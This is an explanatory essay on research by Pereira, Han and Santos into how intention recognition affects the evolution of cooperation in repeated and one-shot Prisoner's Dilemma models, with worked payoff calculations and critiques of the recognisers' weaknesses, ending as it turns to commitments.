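# Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han on intention recognition and the evolution of cooperation

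## The authors, their question and the game they study

Intention recognition means inferring what another agent intends from its actions and their effects. A driver does this when she guesses that the car in front is about to turn. Between 2011 and 2015, Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and Francisco C. Santos, who began the work together in Lisbon, asked how this ability affects cooperation. They modelled populations in which players care only about their own payoffs and copy whoever does well. They gave some players the ability to infer intentions and worked out which kind of player took over.

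Pereira works in logic programming, where a program is a set of facts and rules from which a computer draws conclusions. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021) describes two strands of research. One uses logic programs to model how an individual reasons about moral questions. The other uses evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of competing behaviours, to study morality in groups. Han combined the two as Pereira's doctoral student. Santos had already published on how the shape of a social network affects cooperation, and Han credits him with guiding the evolutionary half of the thesis.

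Han, Pereira and Santos published the two basic models in 2011. *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, in the journal Adaptive Behavior, models the record-based recogniser, a player who judges from a partner's recent moves whether that partner is cooperative. *The Role of Intention Recognition in The Evolution of Cooperative Behavior*, presented at the IJCAI artificial intelligence conference, models the strategy-based recogniser, a player who guesses which of several known strategies a partner is following. The papers label both recognisers IR.

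Both models reappear in Han's thesis of May 2012, *Intention Recognition, Commitment and Their Roles in the Evolution of Cooperation*, which also studies commitments. These are agreements to cooperate that cost something to set up and oblige whoever breaks them to pay compensation. *Corpus-based Intention Recognition in Cooperation Dilemmas*, by Han, Pereira and Santos (Artificial Life, September 2012), gives a longer account of the strategy-based recogniser. *State-of-the-Art of Intention Recognition and its use in Decision Making*, by Han and Pereira (AI Communications, July 2013), reviews the methods by which machines infer intentions. The last paper in the sequence, *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, by Han, Santos and colleagues (Scientific Reports, March 2015), studies players who ask for a commitment only when they are unsure of a partner.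 Tom Lenaerts, one of the examiners of Han's thesis, was a co-author.

Artificial intelligence researchers had worked on intention recognition for about three decades before Han and Pereira studied its role in the evolution of cooperation, with uses ranging from understanding stories to monitoring traffic. Those researchers wanted to infer the intentions of a particular agent, or a small group, quickly and correctly. Han and Pereira call these "small, local settings" and instead consider a large population in which only some members can infer intentions. They ask whether those members spread and, if so, whether the population becomes more cooperative. The ability could spread without increasing cooperation, since a player who can spot a trusting partner can also cheat one.

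The conference paper also gives a practical motive for studying intention recognition. Agents in a mixed system may have different designers, languages and levels of intelligence, and Han and colleagues suggest that inferring intentions may then be their only way to understand one another.

Both 2011 papers describe an "absolute lack" of modelling research on intention recognition in large social settings. The claim is softer a year later, with "few studies" in the Artificial Life paper and a "significant shortage" in the thesis. The softer wording is safer because game theorists had long studied players who respond to a partner's past moves, and the Adaptive Behavior paper cites several such models. The new element was a step of inference, in which the player uses those past moves to judge what kind of partner it faces before choosing its own move.

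### What "intention" means in the models

Researchers distinguish intention recognition from plan recognition, which also identifies the steps an agent intends to take to reach its goal. Both kinds of system usually start with a list of possible intentions and plans for achieving each one. In the first half of his thesis, Han adopts the philosopher Michael Bratman's rich view of intention, in which someone who intends to do something has settled on a course of action and will stick to it unless good reasons to reconsider arise.

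The population models use a simpler notion of intention. For the record-based recogniser, a partner's intention is how cooperative it generally tends to be towards this particular player. For the strategy-based recogniser, it is the partner's strategy, from a list learned in advance. In the 2015 model, it is whether the partner will cooperate in the one game about to begin.

None of these is quite what Bratman meant by intention. A player who always defects, for example, may have no goal beyond the rule itself. The papers' finding that intention recognition promotes cooperation is therefore about the ability to classify partners by disposition or by rule of play. This ability is narrower than the word "intention" suggests, and it is easier to check because the modeller knows every player's true strategy.

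### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

All the models are based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R; if both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the "sucker's payoff" S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

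For most of their calculations the authors use a special case, the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c so that the other player receives a larger benefit b, and a defector pays nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, values that appear in the Artificial Life paper, a player's own payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
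| **Player defects** | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

A player gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does, because a defector avoids the cost of cooperating. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

In the repeated game, another round follows each round with probability w, so the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), or ten when w = 0.9. The repeated game also requires 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Here 2R is 4 and T + S is 2.

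A copier cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies its partner's last move. Over ten rounds, two copiers earn 20 each. A constant defector who meets a copier earns 3 in the first round and nothing more, while the copier loses 1. Two defectors earn nothing from each other. Copiers therefore do better on average than defectors when they make up more than one eighteenth of a large population.

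The 2011 and Artificial Life papers use the repeated game. The 2015 paper uses a single round, so a player has no earlier moves by its partner to learn from. In the Artificial Life paper, Han and colleagues chose the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because they regard it as the hardest dilemma for cooperation and because theorists have explored its strategies so thoroughly. They say they are not claiming that it is a good model of how human cooperation evolved. They expected their recogniser to do well in easier games too, but did not test this in that paper.

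### The standard strategies and their weaknesses

Any new strategy for the repeated game has to compete with several well-known ones. The simplest are AllC, which always cooperates, and AllD, which always defects. AllC keeps cooperating even against AllD, so in the donation game above it loses 1 in every round while AllD gains 3. But AllD earns nothing from other defectors, so it falls behind where cooperators mostly benefit one another.

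The copying strategy in the last example is tit-for-tat (TFT), which won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. It does well as long as nobody makes a mistake. The papers therefore add noise, written ε, which is the probability that a player makes the opposite of the move it intended. Suppose that two TFT players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other player retaliates, while the first cooperates because it is copying the other's previous move. They then swap roles every round until another mistake breaks the pattern, and each averages 1 per round instead of the 2 they would have earned from steady cooperation.

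TFT has a second, slower weakness. In a population of TFT players who make no errors, an AllC player behaves just as they do and earns the same. AllC can therefore become common by chance, through what biologists call random drift. Once it is common, defectors can exploit it.

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) fixes the first fault. It answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives a defection with a fixed probability, which Han and colleagues set at one half in their simulations. A single act of forgiveness can end a feud. Drift towards AllC remains a danger, and forgiveness lowers GTFT's payoff against AllD, because at one half it cooperates with a constant defector in about every second round.

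A player using win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS) starts by cooperating, repeats its last move if the payoff was good (T or R), and otherwise switches. After an accidental defection between two WSLS players, the offender receives T and defects again, while the victim receives S and switches to defection. Both then receive P, both switch, and cooperation resumes. WSLS also resists drift, because a WSLS player who defects by accident against AllC receives T and keeps defecting. WSLS does badly against AllD, because every payoff against a constant defector is bad, so the WSLS player keeps switching and receives S every second round.

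TFT handles defectors well but mistakes badly, and WSLS does the reverse. A player who could tell a mistake from a habit of defecting might handle both, and the two recognisers are attempts to build such a player.

### How a strategy spreads

Evolutionary game theory treats payoff as success and lets success decide which strategies multiply. In these models a population of fixed size N, usually 100, plays the game, each player meeting all the others, and a player's fitness is its average payoff. From time to time a randomly chosen player i compares itself with another randomly chosen player j, and adopts j's strategy with a probability that the Fermi function (a formula from statistical physics) gives:

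p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_j − f_i)))

Here f_i and f_j are the two players' fitnesses, and β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly the difference between them affects the choice to copy. Suppose player i earns 0 and player j earns 2. Player i then copies j with probability 0.88 at β = 1, 0.55 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 0. Players can also misjudge and copy someone less successful. At β = 1, the player who earns 2 would copy the one who earns 0 with probability 0.12. The process can represent social learning or inheritance, with successful individuals leaving more offspring, and Han notes that such dynamics can also be equivalent to a simple form of reinforcement learning.

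Imitation alone eventually leaves everyone with the same strategy, after which nothing can change. The models therefore let a player switch, very rarely, to a strategy picked at random. Such a mutant either dies out or takes over the whole population long before the next one appears. The probability that it takes over is its fixation probability, ρ:

1/ρ = 1 + λ₁ + λ₁λ₂ + … + λ₁λ₂⋯λ_(N−1)

When j players use the mutant strategy, λ_j is the probability that their number falls by one divided by the probability that it rises by one. Under the Fermi rule, this ratio is the exponential of −β times the mutants' payoff advantage. If payoffs make no difference, every λ is 1, the sum is N, and the fixation probability ρ is 1/N. Selection favours a mutant whose fixation probability exceeds this neutral value, which is one in a hundred for a population of 100.

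An example from the Adaptive Behavior paper, with b = 2, c = 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, illustrates the formula for a single AllD player among 99 AllC players. The AllD player's advantage is the cost it avoids, which noise reduces slightly to c(1 − 2ε) = 0.98, so every λ is about 0.907. The sum is roughly 10.7 and ρ is about 0.093. This is 9.3 times the neutral value of 0.01, which matches the result Han and colleagues report.

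A TFT mutant has a harder start among defectors because, with the same settings and an average of ten rounds, TFT earns less than defection until about fifteen of the hundred players use it. The mutant's fixation probability is still 1.6 times the neutral value, because the number of TFT players sometimes passes that point by chance, and their advantage then grows.

One can use the fixation probabilities for every pair of strategies to calculate how a population moves between uniform states over a very long time. The share of time it spends in each state is the stationary distribution. For a population with only AllC, AllD and TFT available, and the settings just described, Han and colleagues obtained 6% for AllC, 40% for AllD and 54% for TFT. The shares differ because TFT replaces AllD fairly slowly, AllC replaces TFT by near-neutral drift, and AllD replaces AllC so fast that the population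 hardly ever stays in the AllC state.

In a second case, with b/c = 3, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, TFT's share fell to 10% and AllD's rose to 86%. A higher benefit ought to help cooperation, so TFT's decline must come from the heavier noise and stronger selection.

These percentages measure time, not rates of cooperation. Even a population made up entirely of TFT players loses many rounds to retaliation when noise is high. The method also assumes mutations so rare that no more than two strategies are ever present together. The simulations in the conference paper drop that restriction and start with all the competing strategies present.

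## Judging a partner by its recent moves

In each round, the record-based recogniser estimates whether its partner generally means to cooperate with it, and acts on that estimate. Han and colleagues used a Bayesian network to make this estimate. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by conditional probabilities, which can be used to infer hidden causes from observations. In their network, the partner's trust in the recogniser affects the partner's intention, which affects the partner's past moves. The recogniser observes only the moves.

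It remembers the last M rounds it has played with each partner. Let P be the number of times the recogniser itself cooperated in those rounds minus the number of times it defected, and let Q be the same difference for the partner. The network then needs three sets of probabilities:

- The partner trusts the recogniser with probability 1/2 + P/(2M). Trust is complete if the recogniser cooperated in all M rounds and absent if it always defected.
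- A partner who trusts the recogniser has a cooperative intention with probability h, and a partner who does not has one with probability 1 − h. Han and colleagues call h the recogniser's optimism and set it at 0.5 or more.
- The partner's record has probability 1/2 + Q/(2M) if the intention is cooperative and 1/2 − Q/(2M) if it is not.

The last of these is not a proper probability distribution. With M = 2, the values for two, one and no cooperative moves are 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.5. But the excess is the same for both intentions, so it doesn't affect the recogniser's comparison of them.

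### From the network to a rule

Before looking at the partner's record, the recogniser has to average over the two possible states of trust. This gives a cooperative intention the probability 1/2 + sP/(2M), where s = 2h − 1. Multiplying by the probability of the record gives a score for each intention, and the recogniser cooperates if the cooperative one scores at least as high:

(1/2 + Q/(2M)) × (1/2 + sP/(2M)) ≥ (1/2 − Q/(2M)) × (1/2 − sP/(2M))

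When one multiplies this out, both sides contain the same constant and the same term in P times Q. These cancel, and what remains is

sP + Q ≥ 0.

The recogniser adds up its partner's recent moves, adds its own with less weight, and cooperates unless the total is negative. Its own moves count because a partner it has treated well has reason to trust it. They have no weight at h = 0.5 and almost as much weight as the partner's moves as h approaches 1.

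In the first round there is no record, so the sum is zero and the recogniser cooperates. In the second round P and Q are each 1 or −1. Since s is below 1 for any h below 1, Q determines the sign of the sum, so the recogniser copies its partner's first move.

### Two rounds of memory

Han and colleagues analysed M = 2 in most detail. From the third round on, P and Q can each be 2, 0 or −2, and the recogniser follows the same rule for every h strictly between 0.5 and 1. It cooperates if the partner cooperated twice, because Q = 2 outweighs even the worst value of sP, and it defects if the partner defected twice. If the partner did one of each, Q is zero and the choice depends on the sign of P, so the recogniser cooperates unless its own last two moves were both defections.

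Suppose two players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. In the table, the first letter of each pair is that player's move.

| | Slip | Next round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two TFT players | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Two WSLS players | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Two recognisers | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |

With b = 3 and c = 1, a pair forgoes 2 points in a round with one defection and 4 in a round with two. Because of the slip, the pair of recognisers loses 2 points in total, the WSLS pair loses 6, and the TFT pair loses 2 in every round of the retaliation that follows.

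The recogniser handles the opposite mistake equally sensibly. When a habitual defector cooperates by accident, the defector's record shows one cooperation and one defection, but the recogniser has lately been defecting against it and continues to do so. TFT would respond by cooperating. The recogniser can tell a mistake from a habit because its own recent moves summarise its earlier assessment of the partner.

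Cooperation between two recognisers is also hard to break. It takes at least three slips close together to move them from steady cooperation into lasting mutual defection, and two can be enough to bring them out of it.

### How the recogniser fared

Han and colleagues repeated their trial of TFT alongside AllC and AllD with the recogniser in TFT's place, and again with WSLS. All the trials used N = 100 and w = 0.9. The strategy under test held the population for these shares of the time:

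| | Recogniser | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| b/c = 2, β = 0.1, ε = 0.01 | 68% | 54% | 4% |
| b/c = 3, β = 1, ε = 0.1 | 91% | 10% | 0% |

The recogniser also came first in all the other settings they tried, which combined two noise levels, two benefit-to-cost ratios and three intensities of selection. Like TFT, it is still open to drift towards AllC, and this drift let defectors hold the population for 25% of the time in the first setting.

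In another trial, all five strategies competed at once, with b/c = 3. The population again consisted of recognisers most of the time. WSLS did much better than before, which Han and colleagues attributed to TFT, since WSLS needs another strategy to remove defectors first. Generous tit-for-tat, which also corrects mistakes, was not among the five.

The formulas behind these comparisons favour the recogniser. In the paper's appendix, the payoffs for TFT and WSLS include the first round, when a defector exploits all three strategies, but the recogniser's payoffs start from the second. With b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the appendix's formulas give a defector 0.03 a round against a recogniser and 0.22 against a TFT player. Counting the first round raises the 0.03 to about 0.21. This lowers the recogniser's share of time in the first setting from 68% to about 61%, still above TFT's.

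Heavier noise causes a second problem, because the recogniser's formulas leave out terms in ε². At ε = 0.1 with b = 3 and c = 1, they give two recognisers 1.85 a round, although noise of that size limits the payoff to 1.8 even for players who always mean to cooperate. Calculating directly from the rule gives 1.71, still well above the 1.54 of two WSLS players and the 1.29 of two TFT players. In an exact calculation for the second setting, the population is made up of recognisers about half the time, defectors almost as often, and TFT players less than 5% of the time. The recogniser therefore keeps its lead over the older strategies.

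### Longer records and more optimism

Han and colleagues simulated recognisers with record lengths of M = 2, 6 and 10, at h = 0.6 and a range of noise levels. Those with longer records defected less against one another and against AllC, and cooperated less with AllD. One accidental move matters less in a record of ten moves than in a record of two. But the games lasted ten rounds on average, so only about a third lasted long enough for a ten-round record to fill up and start dropping old moves.

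A longer record also makes the recogniser slower to respond to a real change. If a partner cooperates for ten rounds and then defects for good, with no noise, a recogniser with M = 2 keeps cooperating through the first two defections. With M = 10, it keeps cooperating through the first seven if h = 0.6 and the first ten if h = 0.9.

"Optimism" is a slightly misleading name for h, because a high value also makes the recogniser slower to forgive. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a partner who reforms must cooperate six times without reward if h = 0.6, and nine times if h = 0.9. With a high h, the recogniser tends to keep doing whatever it has been doing. Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their own analysis. Although h is fixed in their model, they suggest that it should start low, so that an early mistake does not leave a lasting bad impression, and rise as the players get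 to know each other.

### Is the advantage only a longer memory?

TFT and WSLS use only the last round to choose a move, while the recogniser uses at least the last two. Its success might therefore come mostly from its longer memory rather than from intention recognition.

The rule supports this objection. When M = 1, P and Q are always 1 or −1, so the recogniser's choice depends only on the partner's last move and the recogniser is identical to TFT. All of its advantage over TFT must therefore come from remembering more rounds. In his thesis, Han similarly describes the rule as a heuristic that generalises the behaviour of tit-for-tat. The Bayesian network gives a reason for weighing the moves this way, but a player could follow the rule without any idea of trust or intention.

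Tit-for-two-tats, an old strategy that defects only after two defections in a row, would be a fairer comparison. Like the recogniser with M = 2, it forgives a single slip. The recogniser handles defectors better because it stops cooperating after one opening defection, while tit-for-two-tats waits for a second. It also ignores a defector's accidental cooperation, whereas tit-for-two-tats responds by cooperating. Taking its own moves into account therefore gives the recogniser an advantage over judging by two rounds of the partner's moves alone. The paper's trials do not measure the size of this advantage, because none of the rival strategies remembers more than one round.

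### A partner who alternates

Both tit-for-two-tats and the recogniser have a weakness that could not show up in the trials. A partner who strictly alternates between cooperation and defection, starting with cooperation, can exploit them. Against this partner, a recogniser with M = 2 cooperates in the first round and copies the partner's cooperation in the second. After that, the partner's last two moves are always one cooperation and one defection, and the recogniser's own are both cooperation, so it cooperates every time.

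With b = 3, c = 1 and no noise, the alternating partner earns 2 in one round and 3 in the next, an average of 2.5, while the recogniser facing it averages 0.5. Two recognisers playing each other earn 2 each per round. Against TFT or WSLS, which have shorter memories, the alternating partner averages only 1.

Alternators would also spread. Two alternators cooperate and defect in step, so each earns an average of 1 a round, more than the 0.5 a recogniser gets against an alternator. Alternators do better than recognisers by about half the cost of cooperating, however common either strategy is. At β = 0.1, a single alternator would take over a population of recognisers with nearly five times the neutral probability. AllD could then replace the alternators, because it never cooperates and so avoids the other half of the cost.

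A longer memory makes this worse. A recogniser that has always cooperated has P = M, so it keeps cooperating as long as Q is at least −sM. Its partner can meet that condition while cooperating in only a fraction 1 − h of the rounds, provided it cooperates early and (1 − h)M is a whole number. With M = 10 and h = 0.6, the partner needs to cooperate in only four rounds in ten and earns 2.6 a round. With h = 0.9, it needs to cooperate in only one round in ten and earns 2.9.

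Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) later showed how to close this gap. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, they asked which strategies can sustain full cooperation when they respond only to the partner's last few moves. Such a strategy must never defect first, and no partner may gain by departing from full cooperation. For the donation game with two rounds of memory, they proved that it is enough to check two departures, constant defection and strict alternation. To prevent a partner from gaining by alternating, a player who has seen one cooperation and one defection must cooperate with an average probability of at most 1 − c/(2b), which is five sixths when b = 3 and c = 1. Tit-for-two-tats fails this test because it always cooperates in that situation, and the recogniser fails because it does the same against an alternator.

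For players who only count a partner's cooperative moves over n rounds, Glynatsi and colleagues found that the chance of cooperating must fall by at least c/(nb) for each defection remembered. With ten rounds and b/c = 3, that is one thirtieth per defection. A recogniser with M = 10 and h = 0.6 that has always cooperated does not reduce its chance of cooperating until the seventh defection, when it stops cooperating completely.

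### What longer memory does in other models

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, tested every rule of the recogniser's kind in an infinitely repeated game with an error rate of 0.01. A player who remembers two rounds faces 16 possible histories, so there are 65,536 rules that fix a move for each history. They found 11 rules that sustain cooperation and leave a player strictly worse off for switching to any other rule in the set.

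The M = 2 recogniser is not one of the 11 successful rules. After two rounds of mutual defection, all 11 cooperate again, but the recogniser keeps defecting. When the two players' moves differed in both of the last two rounds, all 11 defect, but the recogniser often cooperates. The successful rules belong to or closely resemble a family called all-or-none, whose members cooperate only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds. WSLS is the simplest member, with k = 1.

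These results partly support the objection about memory. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, players with two rounds of memory began to cooperate widely once b/c passed 1.5, while players with one round needed more than 2, so longer memory helps on its own. But the benefit largely disappeared when players remembered how often each side had cooperated but not in which rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues likewise found that longer memory helped much less if players only counted, as the recogniser does. Its clear improvement over TFT may therefore be due in large part to the short list of rivals it faced, whereas in these later simulations any strategy of the chosen type could appear.

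Studies with other sets of strategies have produced different results on how much a longer memory helps. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) pitted 164 strategies against each other in pairs. More than half of the strategies use the entire history of play. Those with long memories and complex behaviour outperformed many simpler ones, and the best invaders tended to be strategies that never defect first but do retaliate. However, the populations had at most 14 members, and some of the strategies had been trained beforehand.

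*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that longer memory supports cooperation when another round is likely, but that short games provide too little history to use. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, found that all-or-none strategies did best with a memory of intermediate length, because players with longer memories had trouble returning to coordinated moves.

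A player with a better memory may not beat one with a worse memory. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) let players with different memory capacities meet, and those with the more complex set of strategies often lost to those with the simpler set. Everyone did best when all players used the complex set, so choosing how much to remember was itself a social dilemma. This matters for a claim that evolution would favour recognisers, since they too would have to spread among players who remember less.

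A rule can forgive mistakes without having the recogniser's weakness. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a computer search of all the fixed rules with three rounds of memory. The search found about seven trillion that recover from mistakes and that no partner can exploit. Among the most successful of these, the most common pattern of recovery is that the player harmed by a mistake defects once while the player who made it cooperates, and then both return to cooperation. One such retaliation would be enough to make alternating unprofitable.

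### The authors' reply

Han best answers these objections in his thesis, in the chapter on the strategy-based recogniser. He writes that he wants to show that natural selection could plausibly have favoured an ability that humans and many other species have, and that a simple model with well-known opponents is enough for that. He is not trying to design the best strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because he thinks nobody could prove that a strategy was the best. He adds that one could include strategies with longer memories and give the recognisers enough memory to match.

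This is a reasonable defence of the modest claim. The recogniser spreads among the strategies Han and colleagues chose, even with corrected payoffs, and needs only two rounds of memory. But in the 2011 paper they also claim that recognisers resist invasion by other strategies, and the alternating partner is a counterexample. More memory would not help under the same rule, because a recogniser with a longer record is at least as easy to exploit. To resist the alternating partner, the recogniser would have to punish some single defections, at least one in six on average when b = 3 and c = 1, and so give up a little of the tolerance that made it successful in noisy games.

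## Identifying a partner's strategy, and asking for a commitment when unsure

When nobody makes mistakes, the record-based recogniser cannot tell AllC from TFT, because both always cooperate with it. A player who wants the highest payoff should treat them differently, since AllC never retaliates against defection and TFT always does. The strategy-based recogniser tries to tell them apart, then plays whatever it expects to earn the most.

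### Learning four strategies from recorded games

This recogniser learns from a plan corpus, a collection of recorded games, each labelled with the strategy used (AllC, AllD, TFT or WSLS). To build it, Han and colleagues played every possible sequence of moves against each strategy, in games of five to ten rounds with 5% noise, and repeated each sequence 20 times. This produced 40,320 games for each strategy.

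Each entry in a record joins a player's move to the outcome of the round before. A TFT player who opens with cooperation, cooperates again after mutual cooperation and then retaliates against a defection leaves the entries EC, RC and SD. E stands for "no previous round", and R and S are the payoffs it received in the previous round. The corpus shows how often each strategy produces each entry. Faced with a new partner, the recogniser computes a score for every strategy I on its list and picks the highest:

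P(I) × P(A₁|I) × P(A₂|I) × … × P(A_k|I)

Here P(I) is the prior probability of the strategy and A₁ to A_k are the partner's entries so far. Han and colleagues multiply the probabilities as if the entries were independent. They justify this on the grounds that each strategy depends only on the previous round, which the entry already includes. In a tie, the recogniser assumes its partner is playing TFT rather than WSLS, and WSLS rather than AllC, because mistaking a player who retaliates for one who does not would lower its payoff.

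On a new set of games with the same noise, the classifier's overall precision was 0.824, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Its precision was 0.999 for AllD, 0.859 for AllC, 0.818 for TFT and only 0.579 for WSLS. WSLS is hard to identify because its choices differ from TFT's only after a round in which it defected, and a short game may contain few such rounds.

The recogniser also learns its replies from the corpus. For each strategy and each outcome of the last round, it compares the average payoff that followed cooperation with the average that followed defection. It learns to defect against AllC and AllD and to cooperate with TFT. It learns to cooperate with WSLS only after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, when WSLS also cooperates. After any other outcome WSLS defects, and if the recogniser defects too, WSLS cooperates again in the next round.

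These replies are not always the best, because the partners in the recorded games moved at random after the choice being studied. A player who always defects against WSLS earns b every second round, an average of b/2 per round. When b is less than 2c, this is more than the b − c per round from steady cooperation, but the recogniser still cooperates.

Han and colleagues point out that a recogniser who knows its partner's strategy needs to remember only the last round. They conclude that its success comes entirely from taking intentions into account, not from a larger memory. But identifying the strategy requires evidence from every round, which TFT and WSLS don't use.

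### How the recogniser plays

Without noise, the first six rounds go as follows:

| Partner | Recogniser's moves | Partner's moves |
|---|---|---|
| AllD | C D D D D D | D D D D D D |
| AllC | C C D D D D | C C C C C C |
| TFT | C C D D C C | C C C D D C |
| WSLS | C C D D C C | C C C D C C |
| Another recogniser | C C D C C C | C C D C C C |

A partner who has cooperated twice looks most like AllC, so the recogniser defects in round 3. AllC keeps cooperating, and the recogniser exploits it for the rest of the game. TFT and WSLS retaliate in round 4, which shows that they are not AllC, and the recogniser cooperates again in round 5.

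Two recognisers mistake each other for AllC and both defect in round 3. They never identify each other correctly, because the list of strategies they choose from doesn't include the recogniser. According to Han and colleagues, the defection makes WSLS the closest match. WSLS cooperates after mutual defection, so this second mistake leads each player to expect cooperation in round 4 and to cooperate too. In a very long game each would eventually mistake the other for AllC again and defect, but with this corpus that takes more than 100 rounds.

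With b = 3 and c = 1, a game of ten rounds gives the player in each row these totals:

| | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against a recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 20 | −10 | −4 |
| **AllD** | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| **Recogniser** | 28 | −1 | 18 |

The recogniser takes almost as much from AllC as AllD does, and loses only 1 to AllD. Its defection in round 3 also reduces what the conditional cooperators earn. By the same count, a recogniser and a TFT player earn 16 each, and a recogniser earns 19 against WSLS, which earns 15. Two TFT players or two WSLS players would earn 20 each.

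Without noise, a single recogniser in a population of TFT or WSLS players earns less than they do. Recognisers can still replace TFT indirectly, because AllC drifts into a TFT population and a recogniser earns 28 from an AllC player, more than the 20 that AllC players earn from one another.

### How long the game must last

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade a population that uses it. Han and colleagues compare the recogniser with AllC and AllD, and conclude that it is stable if

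R(m − 1) > T + P(m − 2),

where m is the number of rounds. The condition says that a recogniser must earn more from another recogniser than AllD does. Both papers state that it always holds when m is at least 3.

That is wrong for some games. The Artificial Life paper justifies the statement with the inequality 2R > T + P, but the rules of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma guarantee only 2R > T + S, and S is smaller than P. In the donation game, the stability condition becomes

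m > (2b − c)/(b − c).

With b/c = 3 the right-hand side is 2.5, so three rounds are enough. With b/c = 2 it is exactly 3, so in a three-round game AllD earns as much from a recogniser as another recogniser does. With b/c = 1.2 it is 7. The mistake does not affect the simulations, because they use ten rounds and the recogniser is then stable whenever b/c is above 1.125.

Han gives two further conditions in his thesis, which also appear in the Artificial Life paper and concern how recognisers fare against AllD before they are established:

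- The recogniser is risk-dominant if m > 2b/(b − c). It then earns more than AllD when each makes up half the population.
- The recogniser is advantageous if m > (2b + c)/(b − c). A single recogniser then takes over a population of AllD with more than the neutral probability, provided the population is large and selection weak.

For ten rounds, these conditions require b/c to be above 1.25 and 1.375.

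### What the simulations found

Han and colleagues simulated populations that began with equal numbers of AllC, AllD and one other strategy, with m = 10, N = 100 and β = 0.1. Recognisers won some runs once b/c reached about 1.2 and all runs once it reached about 1.4, close to the two calculated thresholds. TFT won some runs from about 1.4 and all runs from about 2.1. WSLS never won at any ratio up to 2.4.

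Much of the recogniser's advantage over TFT in this trial comes from exploiting AllC players, who make up a third of the population at the start. AllD also profits from them, but TFT does not. When all three groups are counted, without noise, the recogniser starts ahead of AllD if b/c is above 1.5, while TFT needs 2.33. The advantage does not come from handling defectors better, since against AllD alone, again without noise, TFT becomes risk-dominant at b/c = 1.22, a slightly lower ratio than the recogniser needs.

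A larger trial, with b/c = 2 and 3% noise, began with 80 AllD players and 40 each of AllC, TFT, WSLS, generous tit-for-tat and recognisers. The recognisers always took over, but AllD won when Han and colleagues left them out. The recognisers succeeded even though their corpus contained no games by generous tit-for-tat, so they could only match that strategy to the nearest one they knew.

Recognisers do less well when there is more noise. Han and colleagues calculated how long a population of AllC, AllD, TFT, WSLS and recognisers would spend in each uniform state, with b/c = 3. At 1% noise the population spent the most time as all recognisers, especially under strong selection. At 5% noise this was true only under weak selection, and under strong selection the population spent the most time as all WSLS. The classifier had learned from games with 5% noise, so unfamiliar conditions cannot explain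 why the recognisers lost to WSLS.

### The cost of recognising intentions

Working out a partner's strategy takes effort, so in the Artificial Life paper Han and colleagues subtract a cost from the recogniser's payoff in every round. They calculate how high this cost could be rather than estimating it. For b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds without noise, their formulas show that a population of recognisers can resist invasion by AllD at a cost of up to 1.5 a round. The recogniser remains risk-dominant up to 0.7, and a single recogniser has a better than neutral chance against AllD up to 0.43. These limits are high, given that cooperating costs only 1.

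The cost must be much lower for recognisers to prevail against WSLS. In the population of five strategies with 1% noise, recognisers prevailed when the cost was small, but WSLS overtook them within the range tested, which ended at about 0.1. Han's thesis therefore assumes a cost that is "rather small compared to the cost of cooperation". Cooperation survives when WSLS overtakes recognisers, because WSLS players cooperate with one another.

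### What "promotes cooperation" means here

The published abstract attributes the recogniser's success to the "free exploitation of unconditional cooperators". It may seem odd to say that the recogniser promotes cooperation when it defects against these partners in eight rounds out of ten.

The authors reply that this exploitation prevents the drift towards AllC that undermines TFT. Among recognisers, an AllC player earns −4 while the others earn 18, so AllC cannot spread by drift. The record-based recogniser cooperates with AllC, so it lacks this protection.

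This supports the claim that recognisers benefit the population as a whole. They cooperate with each other in nine rounds out of ten, and AllD won the larger trial when they were absent. But they do not benefit every cooperative player. AllC would earn 20 from another AllC player but loses 4 to a recogniser, and WSLS also does worse against a recogniser than against another WSLS player.

Recognising strategies is useful in these models largely because the recogniser exploits AllC. The papers include no test of a recogniser that identifies strategies in the same way but cooperates with AllC, which would show how much of the result depends on exploitation. Without noise, such a player would earn no more from AllC than TFT does, so it would probably need a b/c well above 1.5 to start ahead of AllD in the three-strategy trial.

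### Asking for a commitment

In a one-round game, neither recogniser has earlier moves to judge from, and other evidence about the partner may be poor. A player can instead ask the partner for a commitment. Pereira and colleagues call this "intention manifestation", the reverse of intention recognition, because the partner declares its intention.

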